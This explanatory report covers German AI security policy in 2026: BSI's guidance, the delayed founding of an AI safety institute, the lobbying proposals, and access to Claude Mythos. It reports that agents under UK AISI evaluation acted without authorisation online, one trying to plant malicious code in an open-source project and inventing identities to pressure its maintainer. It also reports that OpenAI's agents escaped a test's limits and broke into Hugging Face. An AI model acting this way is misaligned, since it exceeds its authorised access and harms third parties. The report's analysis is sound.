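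The index combines scores for attack surfaces, attacks and their impact, with 2024 set at 100. It averaged 170 points in the latest period, which implies about 113 in the one before. Part of the rise comes from larger ransom payments by individual victims, which may be unrelated to AI. The growing number of scans shows that attackers were more active, but it doesn't measure how many of them used AI. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of a worsening situation than of AI causing it.

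According to the BSI summary, AI agents based on language models had become a powerful part of attackers' infrastructure. These agents find vulnerabilities, develop ways to exploit them and combine several of them into new routes of attack. Such work takes much of the expertise that, 22 months earlier, BSI had thought generative AI could hardly replace. The fall in malware sent by e-mail is consistent with this change, because attackers were turning to systems they could reach directly over the internet.

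The OpenAI incident of July 2026 happened just after the reporting period, so the worse rating does not depend on it.

Green members of parliament said in GRÜN DIGITAL's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026) that the new rating was overdue, as the situation had long been critical. They criticised the government for not strengthening BSI enough and for still having no system for dealing with vulnerabilities. BSI also blamed the victims, many of whom had overestimated their defences and neglected basic security measures.

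### Who has to follow the advice?

BSI's guides on language models are not legally binding. In the 2025 edition, "should" means that BSI strongly advises the measure or a comparable one, and "can" means that the measure is optional but may be sensible. BSI assigns each countermeasure to developers, operators or users. It expects organisations to select the measures that fit their situation and does not claim that its list is complete.

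The advice can still influence binding rules. BSI wrote its white paper on explainable AI partly for experts on the committees that work out how to apply the AI Act. It also draws up testing standards with BNetzA under the KI-MIG, so official tests may check for weaknesses that BSI first described in voluntary guides.

BSI also commented on the AI Act, writing for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023 that the regulation of generative AI should depend on the risk and the application (BSI, 2023). The government took the same position in Brussels that autumn.

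This approach suits most of the risks in BSI's guide. The same model is fairly harmless in a mail assistant that can only read messages and much more dangerous in one that can transfer money. The approach suits the danger BSI described in 2026 less well, because attackers can use such models directly.

### What BSI has not covered

BSI's guide reviews other people's research. Alt and colleagues cite Insikt Group, part of the security company Recorded Future, for the claim that a popular language model could write code to exploit critical vulnerabilities. They cite Europol, the EU's police agency, for other forms of criminal use. They present no tests of their own on how much a particular model helps an attacker.

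The agency's work on traffic signs and cryptography shows that it has technical skills. Before 2026, however, it had no right to examine unreleased frontier models and could only have asked developers for voluntary access, as UK AISI does. It now takes part in DE-AISI.

Loss of control is not among the 28 risks in the 2025 edition. The guide does mention a "lack of control on the part of the users", but this refers to their dependence on the provider. It also describes an assistant that makes unwanted purchases because the model has misunderstood a text, and code that breaks out of its isolated sandbox because a human attacker has made the model write harmful code. BSI does not discuss a model that deceives its operators or resists their attempts to stop it. When OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a test in 2026, the German agencies warned mainly about cyberattacks.

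Biological and chemical weapons do not have a heading either. The risk of people using AI to gather knowledge for crimes is broad enough to include them, but BSI's examples are about software vulnerabilities and computer networks. This choice is reasonable for an information security agency, which has no particular expertise in pathogens, but it left a gap in Germany's knowledge because the country had no AI safety institute to deal with such dangers.

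UK AISI started from a different question, as its founding paper shows:

| | BSI's guides | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | How can an organisation use AI safely? | What can a model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
| **Method** | Reviews research and recommends measures | Tests models, some of them before release |
| **Cyberattacks** | Covered in detail | Covered |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Not a separate risk | Covered |
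| **Loss of control** | Not a separate risk | Covered |

A hospital can use BSI's guides to decide what rights to give its mail assistant, which it could not learn from a British test of a model's hacking skills. However, the guides do not help readers judge how dangerous a new model is.

*Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May in the Bundestag's lobbying register, cites UK AISI's evaluations of models such as Claude Mythos. According to the letter, these found that such models could, for the first time, carry out complex attacks on company networks independently, and that Mythos solved a 32-step task. The senders wanted Germany and Europe to act and had reason to stress the danger, but they relied on a British institute for evidence of what the model could do.

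## Why did Germany have no AI safety institute until 2026, and who wanted one?

The clearest reason a German government gave for not founding an AI safety institute was that Germany was dealing with AI through EU law. It gave this reason in January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit. After Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent, the Scholz and Merz governments took two years to decide to create DE-AISI, and most explanations for that wait are inferences. Outside the government, a think tank called for an institute in March 2025, followed by researchers and, in the spring of 2026, the technology industry. They disagreed mainly about whether the institute should study only threats to national security or also AI's effects on privacy, work and public services.

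### What the government told parliament

In November 2023, the government told the Bundestag's digital committee that it planned nothing like the British and American institutes. The AfD soon asked again, and also asked which existing German institution could do the job if the government did not want a new one. The answer was published in January 2024 as the Bundestag's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*. The government did not name an institution in its two-sentence reply to these questions. It said it was following what Britain and the United States were doing, including their plans for institutes, and was pursuing its own approach with the AI Act.

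In the same answer, the government said the research ministry did not attend the Bletchley summit because research questions were not the focus there. But research was one of the main tasks of UK AISI, which Sunak announced at the summit. The German ministry with the most experience of funding such work was therefore absent when the idea first came up.

A few weeks later, the CDU and CSU, then in opposition, asked the government about the EU's AI Office. The government's reply of March 2024, in the Bundestag document *Einrichtung eines AI Offices zur Umsetzung des AI Acts*, described the office's central task as pooling and expanding the EU's knowledge of AI. The members also asked about a remark by Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in the digital ministry. When the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background raised the subject of a German counterpart to the AI oversight bodies emerging around the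 world, Schnorr had said that the government agreed on who should take on this role. The members asked who that was, and the government answered only that a law implementing the AI Act would name the authorities. Schnorr may not have been thinking of research institutes, and the government did not mention one.

Germany endorsed the Seoul text two months later. In an answer from July 2025, the Merz government interpreted that text as including research programmes and supervisory authorities. It listed German research on safe AI at the five university AI centres, at the Weizenbaum Institute and in an IT security programme. By this reading, Germany already had something to contribute. The government also described a new AI advisory centre it was setting up, called BeKI, but the centre's job is to help federal authorities with their own AI projects.

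### Did the coalition agreement promise an institute?

The coalition agreement between the CDU, CSU and SPD, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* (2025), does not appear to have provided for an AI safety institute. The parties' leaders presented it on 9 April 2025. The law firm Noerr's *The role of artificial intelligence in the 21st legislative period* (2025) describes its basic aim as making Germany an "AI nation". According to Mondaq's *Digital Policy Highlights of the German Coalition Agreement 2025*, the parties wanted at least one European "AI gigafactory", a very large computing centre for AI, in Germany. They also wanted to apply the AI Act in a way that encouraged innovation while addressing ethical and safety concerns, and to remove the burdens that its technical and legal details placed on business.

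Bitkom and Pralle et al. both trace the plan for an institute to the Seoul text. Neither mentions a promise in the coalition agreement, though Bitkom would have had good reason to remind the government of one. The agreement contributed indirectly by providing for the National Security Council, which made the decision 14 months later.

### Documented and inferred reasons for waiting

One reason, documented in the government's January 2024 answer, is that it saw the AI Act as its alternative to an institute. Its later reading of the Seoul text suggests a second, since a government that counts research programmes and regulators as its contribution has little need to found anything. Neither fully explains the absence of an institute. France was subject to the same AI Act and had joined Germany in opposing strict rules for models in 2023, but it still announced an institute in February 2025, without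 creating a new legal entity. According to Wählisch, the French institute brings together four existing organisations that work on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. Germany could have made a similar start with BSI and a few research centres.

The change of government probably caused some of the delay. Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024 and Merz took office the following May, so for about six months no government was likely to found a new institution. But Scholz's government had already had nearly six months after the Seoul summit to found one, and Merz's government took 13 months to do so.

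Officials may also have been busy with the law implementing the AI Act. According to a Bundestag paper of September 2024, the government planned to bring the bill to the cabinet in early 2025, but it did not reach the Bundesrat until February 2026. By then Germany had missed the EU deadline for this compulsory law, and the institute, which was optional, was easier to postpone. The Bundestag passed the law in the same week of June 2026 in which the National Security Council approved DE-AISI, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

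A lack of urgency fits the dates better. Fox and Leicht, whose proposal is described below, complained in March 2025 that AI came up in German politics only as a catchword. Three groups had argued for an institute, with no visible result, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The decision came about two months later. According to the report published by Newswav, digital minister Karsten Wildberger named Mythos as an example of the models the new body should test quickly. The link to urgency is still an inference, and ministries may have started discussing an institute before Mythos.

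### The think tank and the researchers

KIRA, a non-profit think tank on AI risks and impacts, made the earliest detailed proposal for an institute. Its paper, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025), came out on 17 March 2025, during the coalition negotiations. KIRA's entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, dated 26 March, shows that it sent the paper to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, the economics ministry and the ministry for digital affairs and transport, which Merz split up within two months.

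Fox and Leicht wanted a narrow mandate with at most three aims. The institute would spot new trends in AI early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats that AI makes possible. They did not want it to study the social effects of AI in general or to add to the AI Act's rules.

Fox and Leicht argued that Germany could not count on other countries to tell it what they found. The American and British institutes might share a discovery late, or not at all, if it mainly affected their own national interests. They would also want assurance that somebody in Berlin could judge the information and act on it, so Germany needed expertise even to benefit from other countries' work. Fox and Leicht mention a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed a US-led coalition that included Britain, Canada, Australia and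 New Zealand but not Germany.

They overstated their case when they wrote that Germany had recommended in 2024 that countries found such institutes. The signatories in Seoul only commended and supported work to found them. They also wrote that Germany was missing from the international network "contrary to original plans", but did not say whose plans these were.

KIRA has no obvious commercial stake in an institute, but it does have an interest as an organisation. An institute would make KIRA's subject a permanent concern of the state, and the state would probably listen to KIRA more.

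Scientists were calling for an institute at about the same time. Fox and Leicht cite a recent open letter from well-known German AI researchers, who pointed out that a "second wave" of institutes was already forming abroad while Germany lacked a coordinated approach. Seven researchers later developed a concept for a German AI Safety Institute, or DAISI. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* names them:

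- Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI,
- Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, a research centre for information security,
- Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute,
- Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg.

Pralle and colleagues write that a group of researchers proposed a "broader design" in October 2025. They do not name the group, but the design is probably DAISI, which fits their description. Baum described the institute as "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, German industry, science, politics and agencies such as BSI and BNetzA. He and his colleagues wanted it to enable the use of AI, not to slow it down. CERTAIN says that BSI and the digital and interior ministries were already in talks by the time Mythos drew attention to the subject.

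Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, called for an institute in February 2026 but did not discuss its legal form or funding in the DFKI press release. Three of DAISI's authors also work at DFKI, so the two calls are not quite independent.

DFKI could also expect to benefit. It runs CERTAIN, which has Baum on its board and says its purpose is to develop procedures for testing and certifying AI (CERTAIN, 2025). An institute with close links to standards bodies would be a natural partner or customer. DFKI and CISPA both have sites in Saarbrücken, which later competed to host the institute, and several research institutions in Saarland supported the bid. These interests don't make the researchers wrong, and people who can test AI will usually already work for an organisation that does.

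### Industry joins after Mythos

The German AI Association, which had more than 600 member companies, wrote to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine ministries on 7 May 2026. KIRA had written to four recipients a year earlier. In *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, the association warned that Mythos had completed a simulated takeover of a company network in three out of ten attempts, and that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable information about what they could do.

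In the letter, KI Bundesverband asked for a national AI cyber task force, not an institute. Experts from business, science and the security agencies would analyse advanced models and work out how to detect and stop attacks, in a single project with a tight schedule. The association also wanted research funding for red-teaming, European AI tools for cyber defence and a place for AI models in BSI's standard catalogue of security measures. It called for an institute only in its *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying register entry dated 29 June, three weeks after the National Security Council's decision. The only document attached to the entry is the letter of 7 May.

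The danger the association described was real, but its remedies would create business for companies like its members. Many of them develop AI, and some could sell the defensive tools it wants the state to build up. The association also offered its own cybersecurity working group to support the process.

Bitkom published the most detailed industry proposal in June 2026. The association has more than 2,300 members, 82 percent of them headquartered in Germany. Bitkom would give the institute four main tasks: testing frontier models, regularly informing the government about their development, researching safeguards and working with foreign institutes. The institute would send its reports to the Chancellery, the digital, interior and defence ministries and the National Security Council. It would tell the government early what the models could do but, unlike the task force in the AI Association's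 letter, would not help to repel attacks.

Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wants the state to release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires outstanding experts.

OpenAI was the last to declare its support, in a register entry of 5 August titled *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). The company says in one sentence that it supports an institute in Germany and is contributing its experience from abroad. The government had already decided to create one by then, so the entry is more evidence of lobbying about the institute's design than about whether to create it. OpenAI has an interest in the design because the institute would want to test its models.

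| Proposer | Date | Mandate | Legal form | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA | March 2025 | AI and national security; advice and research | Federally owned company | About €60 million a year as a guide |
| DAISI researchers | Probably October 2025 | Broad, linking science, industry and agencies | A "roof" over existing work | No figure in CERTAIN's summary |
| Krüger | February 2026 | Following AI and its risks; advice | Open | No figure |
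| German AI Association | May 2026 | Defence against AI cyberattacks | Task force; an institute from June | No figure |
| Bitkom | June 2026 | Frontier models and national security | Federally owned company | €100 million for two years, then €75 million a year |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Open | Open | No figure |

### A laboratory for threats or an institute for society?

Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies are responsible for them. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers want a broader remit that includes privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement.

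If a company used a language model to rank job applicants, Bitkom's institute might test whether the model can break into computer networks, but it would not examine whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants. An institute with the wider remit could also study that, and whether the staff who are meant to check the ranking ever overrule it.

Harm of this everyday kind is well documented. DFKI's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report mentions evidence that doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and less able to detect tumours. A national security laboratory would probably never look at such a case, because no attacker was involved and the danger did not depend on an especially powerful model.

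There are still practical reasons for a narrow remit. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers deciding whether to grant pre-deployment access need to know whether the institute is a scientific partner or might later move towards regulation. If the remit is unclear, Germany could lose that access. Bitkom speaks of "mission discipline" and fears that politicians could more easily use an institute with too many subjects for their own purposes. Bitkom would also exclude promoting the AI industry and building data centres from the institute's work, so its list of exclusions goes beyond matters that are awkward for companies.

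Still, the list of four permitted subjects is convenient for Bitkom's members. They have to comply with data protection and labour law, and a well-funded public laboratory could produce evidence against their products. The four subjects are almost the same as the four risks that signatories of the EU's code of practice must examine, so developers who have signed the code have already agreed to do tests of this kind.

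The narrow remit is the better choice for a new institute, mainly because no German body was testing frontier models before their release, while data protection authorities, BNetzA and the courts already deal with privacy and AI at work, however imperfectly. Even €75 million a year would be little money for building up both fields at once. But the everyday harms also need to be studied, and Bitkom's plan relies on bodies that do not have comparable money for research.

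### Why KIRA and Bitkom want a state-owned company

KIRA and Bitkom both propose a GmbH, a limited company under private law, with the federal government as its only owner. KIRA models this on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation, while Bitkom uses UK AISI as its example. The main purpose is to hire people faster and pay them more.

Federally funded bodies normally have to respect the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a rule against paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Founding a company does not by itself create an exemption. SPRIND has its own law, which lets it pay more where there are compelling reasons, and Pralle and colleagues stress that a new institute would need similar legislation. SPRIND can also carry over 30 percent of its annual federal funding to later years. With the same right and €75 million a year, the institute could save €22.5 million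 for an important new model.

Bitkom suggests that the cabinet set up the company quickly and that a law then provide the exemption on pay and, later, access to classified documents. Under this plan, the institute might have to recruit its technical head and founding team before it could legally offer them exceptional salaries, even though Bitkom considers these hires decisive and wants to tie the funding to them.

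KIRA's register entry also combines a GmbH, an exemption from the pay rule and eventual access to classified material. KIRA last updated the entry on 30 June 2026, and its original article mentions only the GmbH and competitive conditions for staff, so it is unclear who first combined all three.

A company would not automatically be independent. Fox and Leicht want scientific and political independence, but according to Pralle and colleagues, the government as sole shareholder would appoint the director and could give instructions. Wählisch warns that a new government can quickly redirect such a body, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it renamed the American institute and gave more weight to competitiveness. He recommends stable funding, openness about research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. Germany could write that freedom into the company's statutes,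 but a majority in parliament could still cut the company's budget.

The proposed sums follow the British example. Fox and Leicht took their figure of about €60 million a year from Britain's planned spending at the time, and Bitkom's €75 million matches UK AISI's later budget. Either would be far more than the €7.9 million Germany spent on projects for safe and ethical AI in 2024.

### The case against a new institute

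Some politicians wanted a stronger BSI, which arguably already did much of this work. Giving it more staff would have been simpler than creating a new institution, but BSI is an information security agency, and biological weapons are outside its field. Pralle and colleagues add that BSI has enforcement powers, which could make developers reluctant to show it confidential models. The gap in expertise is the more convincing argument against relying on BSI. A clear agreement limiting what the agency could do with the information might still earn developers' trust, but it would not supply experts on pathogens.

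In 2024 the government implied that the AI Office made a German institute unnecessary. Fox and Leicht reply that the office has no mandate for national security, and that an institute that does not regulate can build a more trusting relationship with companies. Germany also has little influence over the office's work. When the CDU and CSU asked in 2024 whether the government could formally influence the office's decisions, the Bundestag paper referred them to the AI Board, which advises the Commission and has one representative from each member state. Berlin therefore cannot order the office to test a model that worries German ministries. The office does have a legal right to demand information from developers, which none of the German proposals would give the institute, so the two would complement each other.

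Baum himself raised the danger of fragmentation and warned against simply building "another centre". Germany already had a research institute with almost the same name as DE-AISI, the Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists research fields including AI engineering, secure data exchange and protecting the computer systems on which AI runs, but not testing frontier models for the government. According to DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025), the institute was working in October 2025 with Japan's AI safety institute, a member of the international network, to link its own toolkit for checking data quality with the Japanese evaluation tools. The German state had no institute of its own to send to that network at the time.

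To address fragmentation, Baum proposes an umbrella organisation connecting existing centres, while Bitkom proposes a precise division of tasks. An umbrella organisation would make good use of people already working in Germany, but it could become a way of distributing money among them. Bitkom's approach makes it clearer who is responsible, provided the new body can hire enough experts without taking too many from existing bodies. France has shown that combining existing organisations can be a quick way to start.

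Germany could also have relied on UK AISI, which had the staff and early access to models. This was the cheapest option, but Fox and Leicht's doubts about it looked more justified after September 2026, when the Americans temporarily kept new models from the British as well. This also weakens the case for a German institute, which could hardly expect better access than UK AISI. A German institute could at least have tested the models once they were public and assessed the developers' claims about them.

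Another objection is that the tests can cause harm. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to place malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. UK AISI discovered and disclosed the incident itself and set out to change its methods. Wählisch concludes that a German institute needs strict limits on outside access, constant monitoring and independent reviews of serious incidents. These precautions cost money and slow the work down. But developers run risky tests too, as OpenAI's agents showed the same month, so not having a public institute would not remove the danger.

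Finally, an institute may find a serious risk and be unable to do anything about it. Wählisch asks which authority could then demand changes from the company and when the public should learn of the danger. None of the proposals with a detailed mandate fully answers these questions. KIRA and Bitkom keep the institute out of regulation so that companies will cooperate. Its findings can therefore lead to binding measures only if somebody passes them to the AI Office. If the institute does that regularly, developers may become less willing to give it access.

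## How did the dispute over access to Claude Mythos affect Germany?

When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos in April 2026, BSI could talk to the developers but could not test the model, and German banks could not use it to search their own software for flaws. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models for almost three weeks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos by September, but no known report up to early December says that BSI or another German authority has done so. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted Europe to ask for access, while the interior and digital ministers argued that Germany and Europe had to catch up in AI.

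### What the model could do

Mythos is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a computer. The Next Web attributes this to the model's broader ability to understand and modify complex programs. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. The Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that the model could exploit such vulnerabilities by itself.

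It matters who first finds a flaw in a bank's software, because the bank can repair it but a criminal can use it to break in. At a German press briefing in May, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026), one expert argued that finding vulnerabilities is practically always good, because AI does not put them into the software and people already use that insecure software every day.

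Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by sharing a preview version of the model through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it. The preview went to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. Only one bank, JPMorgan Chase, took part at first. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of major American banks to warn them about the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*.

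The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had also tested Mythos and published its results within a week of the announcement on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. The other tests simulate a long attack, in which the model has to get into a network and move through it.

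The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to complete the simulated network takeover that the German AI Association later cited, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no security monitoring or defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

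In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six completions of the first simulation could partly be luck. The success in the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

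UK AISI also revised its estimate of how fast such abilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump.

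Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* summarises one of their arguments: GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because a second company had reached a similar level within weeks.

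### April: BSI talks, but cannot test

Within days, BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that personal discussions with the developers had given her agency some insight into how Mythos worked, but that BSI had not been able to test it. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* reports that she took Anthropic's claims very seriously and expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". She also said the matter raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

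Germany was comparatively well informed about Mythos, although it had little more than Anthropic's own account. Politico spoke to officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which summarises the survey, adds that ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but the question of whether it had access to Mythos went unanswered.

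heise online's *Anthropic* describes the EU authorities as formally powerless because Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market, but the law was not quite that clear. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. The Commission said it was still examining the legal implications.

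German banks, already in talks with the authorities about Mythos, were worried because many of them still run old software. Kolja Gabriel, a board member of the German Banking Association, told Reuters in a report published by The Star that he expected a series of software updates shortly. Germany benefited indirectly from such updates, since a flaw that Microsoft repairs with the help of Mythos disappears from German computers once their owners install the update. But Microsoft's updates do not repair programs that German banks wrote for themselves decades ago.

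The Bundesbank wanted banks to have access to Claude Mythos. On 21 April its president, Joachim Nagel, told a conference in Rome that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). British financial institutions received access that spring while banks in the euro area were still waiting.

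Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, went further a week later. He wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for the technology. Theurer said that banks were aware of the threat but, without using Mythos, could not test which vulnerabilities it would find (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). He also warned that companies could become dependent on help from the state. Sources had told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon.

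The Bundesbank and BSI needed access to Mythos for different reasons. A bank wants to run the model on its own software and fix the flaws it finds, while a testing body wants to assess the danger. If BSI had received Mythos for a few weeks of tests, it could have told the German government more about the threat, but the banks still could not have checked their own software.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that even CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, had no access to Mythos, although other parts of the US government were using it.

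### May: OpenAI makes an offer

On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for cybersecurity work. OpenAI offered the model to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, and promised briefings by its engineers. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026).

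The offer was valuable to the EU if GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos. European officials could study what a model of this class could do, and companies could start looking for flaws in their own systems. The offer was also good publicity for OpenAI while European politicians were angry with its main competitor. OpenAI could still decide who used the model and for how long.

Anthropic was not entirely free to do the same. Schaefer writes that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos over security concerns. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that another possible explanation was that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little bureaucracy and a low risk of leaks. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said UK AISI had a proven track record.

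Concern had spread to Germany's finance ministry, which warned that models like Mythos posed significant risks to financial stability, although no harm had occurred, according to the OECD's *German Finance Ministry Warns of AI Cyberattack Risks to Financial Stability* (2026).

The negotiations with Anthropic seemed to succeed at the end of May, after Commission officials travelled to San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. A day later, Anthropic announced access for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, in fields such as power, health care and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name them. German companies may well have been among them, but this is not confirmed.

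### June: the US government intervenes

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*.

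The US government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company obeyed the order but disagreed with it, saying that its own tests had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its relations with the Trump administration were already poor because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order restricted the use of a finished model, whereas earlier American export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

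No German authority is known to have had access to Mythos, but the order affected Germany more broadly because it also covered Fable 5, a commercial product available to people and companies there. A German software firm that had begun to rely on Fable 5 lost access overnight and could do nothing about it. The debate in Germany, which before June had been about getting into a small group of testers, was now also about whether an ordinary American product could become unavailable from one day to the next.

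Some early users of the older Mythos Preview kept access after the cut-off, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, which was supposed to join the programme that month, was shut out.

Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt responded on 16 June by describing an AI race in which helping to shape new technology was an advantage. He warned that otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims". In dpa's *Minister* (2026), Dobrindt does not criticise the American order or demand access. That may have been diplomatic caution towards an ally whose intelligence Germany needs. The National Security Council had approved DE-AISI four days before the order, so the order cannot have prompted that decision.

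On 26 June, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. An American power company could therefore get the model back, but a German one could not, however good its security was. A source told Reuters that the group included more than 100 companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the government did not explain how it chose them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the idea of the government "picking the customers".

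On 1 July, ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026) reported that the US government had ended the wider block and that the technology was becoming available again. By then CISA, which did not have Mythos in April, was reportedly using it to look for flaws in government software, according to Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026).

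### July: Wildberger calls for self-sufficiency

At the end of July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger connected the incident with Germany's dependence on foreign developers. In an interview published by Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that Europe had limited insight into what foreign models could do and that access to them could be restricted at short notice. He wanted Europe to build AI systems that could compete with the best, and asked why more European companies were not investing in data centres. He said that energy in Germany was expensive, but not prohibitively so.

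If Washington cut off Fable again, as it did in June, a European frontier model would give companies an alternative, and banks could use it to search their software. Building one would take years and a great deal of money, however, and Germany's best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha, had already given up training foundation models. German officials would also still need to test American and Chinese models to learn what they can do, because an attacker will use the best model available, wherever it comes from.

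### Has BSI received Mythos since?

Reports from June leave it unclear whether Germany received access. On 9 June, dpa wrote that the German government "initially" had not received access, which could mean that it did later. But in the same report, published by Newswav, dpa said only that BSI was in contact with Anthropic. BSI may have tested the model without announcing it, as security agencies do not always say which tools they use.

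German researchers have had at least indirect contact with Claude Mythos. The Max Planck Society reported in May that researchers at its Institute for Security and Privacy and at other institutions had commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI. That wording suggests that the companies ran the tests, so the researchers may not have had independent access.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the access came three months after Anthropic's offer and did not include the newest version, 5.1.

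| Body | April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI** | Tests Mythos Preview and publishes results | Tests a newer version in May |
| **CISA (US)** | No access | Reportedly using Mythos by early July |
| **ENISA (EU)** | No known access | Offer around 1 June; testing Mythos 5 by September |
| **BSI (Germany)** | Talks with Anthropic, no test | No known report of access |

ENISA's tests may be useful to Germany if Anthropic's terms let the agency share its findings with BSI. A three-month delay is still serious because the abilities in question may double in less than five months.

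Plattner had become more demanding by October. According to a dpa report, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, she said that voluntary commitments by AI companies were not enough and called for technical regulation to make clear who owns an AI system, what its task is and what it is allowed to do. Her demand concerned the security of AI products and would not by itself give BSI a right to examine a model that a company has not released.

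### Would an institute have made a difference?

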